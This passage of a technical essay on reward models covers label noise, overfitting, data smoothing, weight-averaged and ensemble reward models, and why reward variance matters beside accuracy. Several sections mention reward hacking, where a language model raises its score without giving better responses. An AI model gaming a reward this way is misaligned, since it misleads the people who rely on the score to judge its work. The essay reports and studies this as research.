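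The point where the curves flatten therefore depends on the test. Accuracy on the three datasets of human and GPT-4 judgements levelled off at around 3 million comparisons. When the 72-billion-parameter model instead picked the best of 256 responses, its results peaked at 0.6 million comparisons on Alpaca Eval, whose AI judge favours longer responses, but kept improving until 10 million on Arena Hard, whose judge is instructed to value concision. Adjusting for length and formatting made the largest model better than the 7-billion-parameter one on most of the human and GPT-4 judgements, but more training data still did not help, which Wang and colleagues do not explain.

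The largest model's training loss also dropped suddenly after about 12.6 million comparisons, and the gradient briefly spiked at the same time. No smooth rate predicts a sudden drop like this, but one run is not enough to tell whether it would happen again.

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned models without the StackExchange training, using datasets of about 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 comparisons. Between the smallest and largest datasets, agreement with Chatbot Arena votes rose by only about 3 percentage points, from 63.3 to 66.2 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 64.8 to 68.1 per cent for the largest model. Accuracy on mathematics rose by 8 and 9 points respectively. The datasets also differ in source and quality, so these results are only a rough substitute for a learning curve.

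Poor labels can explain why a larger dataset does not help. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected public preference data and checked the labels using human annotators, language models and earlier reward models. In an early version of the project, adding 12 million unchecked comparisons did not improve the initial model. Adding checked comparisons kept raising the average benchmark score. Training on about 290,000 checked comparisons, 1.8 per cent of a 16-million-comparison dataset, was enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

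The kind of checking also mattered. In a smaller test, Liu and colleagues started from a model with an average score of 71.0. Data from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score to 71.4, while data from annotators who also had guidelines, search engines and AI assistants raised it to 74.2. Filtering by language models alone added just 0.1 points. These results fit the theory of wrong labels, in which more data removes random errors but not shared ones.

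The final models all used the same 26 million checked comparisons, so their scores show how much the pretrained model matters.

| Pretrained model | Average benchmark score | Agreement with Chatbot Arena votes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 70.9 | 65.3% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 75.2 | 67.6% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 77.8 | 69.5% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 79.3 | 70.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 85.8 | 77.3% |

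The two 8-billion-parameter models differ by 6.5 points, more than the gain from making the Qwen3 model nearly five times larger. A rate that depends only on the numbers of comparisons and parameters cannot explain this difference. The pretrained features determine which rewards a model can learn easily from a given dataset. But these scores are averages over benchmarks and provide little information about the exponent of the loss curve.

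Batch size may also matter. Wang and colleagues found that larger batches worked better for a fixed number of steps, but 256 steps use 0.64 million comparisons with batches of 2,500 and 10.2 million with batches of 40,000, so the gain may come from the extra data. Liu and colleagues raised the batch size from 256 to 10,240 and saw no change in final performance, though the larger batches used about 35 per cent less computation.

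### How label noise flattens a curve

If each test label is wrong with probability ε, independently of everything else, a model that agrees with a share a of the correct labels agrees with a share

ε + (1 − 2ε)a

of the recorded ones. At ε = 0.2, no model can be expected to score above 80 per cent. Raising the true accuracy from 90 to 95 per cent raises the measured accuracy only from 74 to 77 per cent. Genuine disagreement limits measured accuracy in the same way.

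For the same reason, the loss cannot fall below the entropy of the labels. A flat curve may mean the model has reached this limit, that its class cannot fit the remaining pattern, or that new comparisons add nothing useful. Collecting several labels for each test pair would help distinguish these cases.

Noise can even make the loss rise while the ranking stays the same. Suppose A wins 74 per cent of the test labels for a pair. As the model's predicted probability that A wins rises from 0.5 to 0.74, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.57. If cleaner training data then push the prediction to 0.9, the loss rises to 0.68, although the model still prefers A. Multiplying all the scores by a suitable constant would remove this overconfidence. Wang and colleagues refitted such a constant in their analysis of style, but more training data still brought no improvement, so overconfidence alone does not explain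 their flat curves.

### Why repeated passes overfit

Developers usually stop after one or two passes, because more passes make the model fit the noise in individual labels. Suppose, for example, that a pair with a free score gap appears once in the training data, and that A would beat B 75 per cent of the time. The gap starts at zero and the step size is 1. If the label favours A, the predicted probability that A wins is 0.62 after one pass and 0.91 after ten. If the label favours B, these are the predicted probabilities that B wins. Averaging over both cases gives the following losses.

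| Passes | Loss on the training label | Expected loss on a new label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.95 |

One pass over the data improves on a coin toss, but ten passes give much worse results than no training. A model with shared features overfits less, because fitting one wrong label also changes its predictions for similar pairs. A large network can still fit the wrong label by using a feature specific to that comparison.

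Zhu, Jordan and Jiao proposed a remedy in 2024, in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, after observing that reward models got worse after the first pass. Their method updates the model on the data and then updates the data with the model. After each pass, it replaces every label by

(1 − β) × current label + β × predicted probability,

where β is between 0 and 1. If a pair occurs often, its score gap approaches the observed win rate before the labels have changed much. If a pair occurs once, its label moves towards the model's initial prediction of 0.5 before the gap has grown far.

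For a single pair, the final gap can be worked out directly. Let n be the number of times the pair occurs, s the share of labels that favour A, and γ a small step size. Each pass changes the gap g by about nγ × (label − prediction) and the average label by −β × (label − prediction). The quantity g/(nγ) + label/β therefore stays constant. Training stops changing anything once the label equals the prediction, which gives

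g = (nγ/β)(s − σ(g)).

An ordinary fit with a penalty of (β/2γ)g² on the gap g satisfies the same equation. When γ/β = 1, a single label for A gives a predicted probability of 0.60 that A wins, no matter how many passes training makes over that label. If A wins 750 of 1,000 comparisons, the prediction is 0.749. Smoothing therefore has a strong effect on rarely compared pairs but almost none on common ones.

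In experiments by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, smoothing did better than ordinary training, but it cannot correct errors that annotators share. If most labels favor confident but false answers, the model learns to score those answers higher, and smoothing then weakens the few labels from annotators who checked the facts.

### How much do identical training runs differ?

Even with the same data and settings, two training runs can give different reward models. In *Towards Reliable Alignment*, Banerjee and Gopalan (2024) show ten reward models that give clearly different scores to one correct answer about who created Superman. Banerjee and Gopalan first trained one copy of the language model Gemma-2B-it on about 50,000 comparisons until the loss reached 0.3, then froze it and trained ten linear heads on top. The ten models therefore share almost all their parameters, although the paper describes them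 as identical and independently trained.

Across four sets of benchmark prompts, the variance of the ten heads' scores for a preferred response ranged from 3 to 14, with a median above 3 in each set. The differences between the scores of preferred and rejected responses also varied across heads, so the spread can't be explained only by a constant added to all of a head's scores, which would leave every comparison unchanged.

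Banerjee and Gopalan attribute the spread to limited data and random optimisation. But all the heads saw the same comparisons, and because the method sums their losses at each step, they also saw the same batches. A linear head's loss is convex, and runs on the same comparisons move closer together, as in the proofs for constant step sizes. The remaining differences must come mostly from the starting weights, which training corrects only slowly in directions with low curvature. The experiment therefore mainly measures incomplete optimisation. It leaves out the sampling error that a new set of comparisons would reveal and the differences between separately trained networks.

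### Averaging iterates, weights or predictions

The variance formula for correlated labels also applies to the scores of several reward models. If ten models' scores each have a variance of 4 around a common mean and their errors are independent, the average score has a variance of 0.4. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the average is 2.2, because averaging does not reduce an error that all the models make.

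Iterate averaging, which averages the weights from different steps of one training run, reduces the noise from the gradient steps but not the sampling error. The Polyak–Juditsky theorem justifies it for a linear head. For whole networks, the evidence is experimental and comes largely from other tasks. Izmailov and colleagues showed in 2018 that averaging the later weights of a run improved the test accuracy of image classifiers.

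Weight averaging combines the final weights of several runs into a single model. For linear heads on the same features, this gives exactly the same scores as averaging the predictions. For neural networks, it can fail completely. For example, a network that computes max(0, x) − max(0, −x) outputs x, and swapping its two hidden units leaves the output unchanged. But averaging its weights with those of the swapped copy makes every weight zero, so the output is always zero. The method works better if all runs start from the same pretrained model and stay close enough for the score to be nearly linear in the weights between them.

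Ramé and colleagues applied this to reward models in *WARM* (2024). They fine-tuned several copies of one pretrained model with different settings and averaged the weights. Averaging preserves features that help in every run and tends to weaken patterns that a run picked up from individual wrong labels. In a summarisation task, a language model trained with the averaged reward model won 79.4 per cent of comparisons against one trained with a single reward model. This win rate shows a practical benefit but does not measure how much of the improvement came from lower variance. Google's Gemma 3 report (2025) lists weight-averaged reward models among several components of training.

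A prediction ensemble keeps all the models and averages their scores for each response. It works even if the networks have quite different weights, but scoring a response with ten models takes ten times as much computation as with one, unless the models share layers. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that ensembles of separately pretrained models generalised better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Both kinds reduced reward hacking, where a language model obtains high scores without giving better responses, but some remained because all members sometimes made the same mistake.

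An ensemble can also measure uncertainty. Banerjee and Gopalan penalised changes to the language model GPT-2 where their ten heads disagreed. They trained 40 policies with this penalty and compared them with ordinary policies that had moved equally far from the original model. A larger reward model judged the results.

| Policies | Mean reward | Variance between policies |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 0.19 | 0.002 |
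| With the uncertainty penalty | 0.22 | 0.012 |
| Ordinary training | 0.34 | 0.06 |

The penalty reduced both the variance and the average improvement by four fifths. Their theorem guarantees a lower risk of doing worse than the original model, but it assumes that errors for different responses are independent. Linear heads violate this assumption because an error in one weight affects every response that has the corresponding feature.

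### Why higher accuracy may not train a better language model

Reinforcement learning depends on how far apart the scores are, which accuracy does not measure. Suppose a language model is equally likely to give either of two responses. The gradient of its expected reward with respect to the log odds between them is a quarter of the difference in their scores. If the difference is 0.1 instead of 1, the language model initially improves ten times more slowly, although the ranking is the same.

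In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) express this in terms of reward variance, the variance of the scores over the language model's own responses to a prompt. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least of order V^(−1/3), where V is the average reward variance at the start. Cutting V by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum tenfold. The bound holds because low variance makes the gradient small and keeps it from growing quickly.

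A perfectly accurate reward model can have almost no variance in its scores if it rates all the likely responses nearly equally. A model that gives one excellent response a high score and ranks all the others in reverse orders very few pairs correctly, at most 0.2 per cent when there are 1,000 possible responses. Razin and colleagues prove that training with the second model can be much faster than with the first, in a simplified setting where each response has its own adjustable probability.

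In their experiments, an existing reward model served as the true reward. They trained five others on its labels, using different proportions of responses from Pythia-2.8B, the language model they wanted to improve. They also compressed the true scores without changing the ranking. The table shows three of the five trained models and both versions of the true reward, rescaled to have comparable variances.

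| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's responses | Accuracy on other responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Pythia's responses only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from Pythia | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from Pythia | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True ranking, compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed version increased the true reward more slowly than less accurate models did. In the first couple of passes, one of the trained models worked better than the true reward. With longer training, the true reward under the imperfect models levelled off sooner and could fall because of reward hacking, so accuracy matters more the longer training continues.

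After one pass, the improvement in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.51 with accuracy on other responses. It correlated at 0.94 with a combination of variance and accuracy. These figures come from only six reward models, one designed to have perfect accuracy and low variance, so they are better as an illustration of the mechanism than as a prediction of how ordinary reward models will perform.

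Multiplying all scores by a constant increases the variance, but it also weakens the penalty for moving away from the original language model. Some training methods, such as the GRPO algorithm that Wang and colleagues used, divide the scores for each prompt by their standard deviation, which removes any common scale. But if the reward model barely distinguishes the responses, the division also magnifies the errors in its scores.

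The best reward model can also differ between language models, because each produces different responses. Razin and colleagues tested four public reward models with several language models, and none gave the largest improvement in true reward for every language model. Training on the reward model with the highest variance always raised that model's own score the most, but the model was too inaccurate for this to improve the true reward. In best-of-N sampling, where a developer generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest score, only the ranking affects the choice, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal, whatever its variance.
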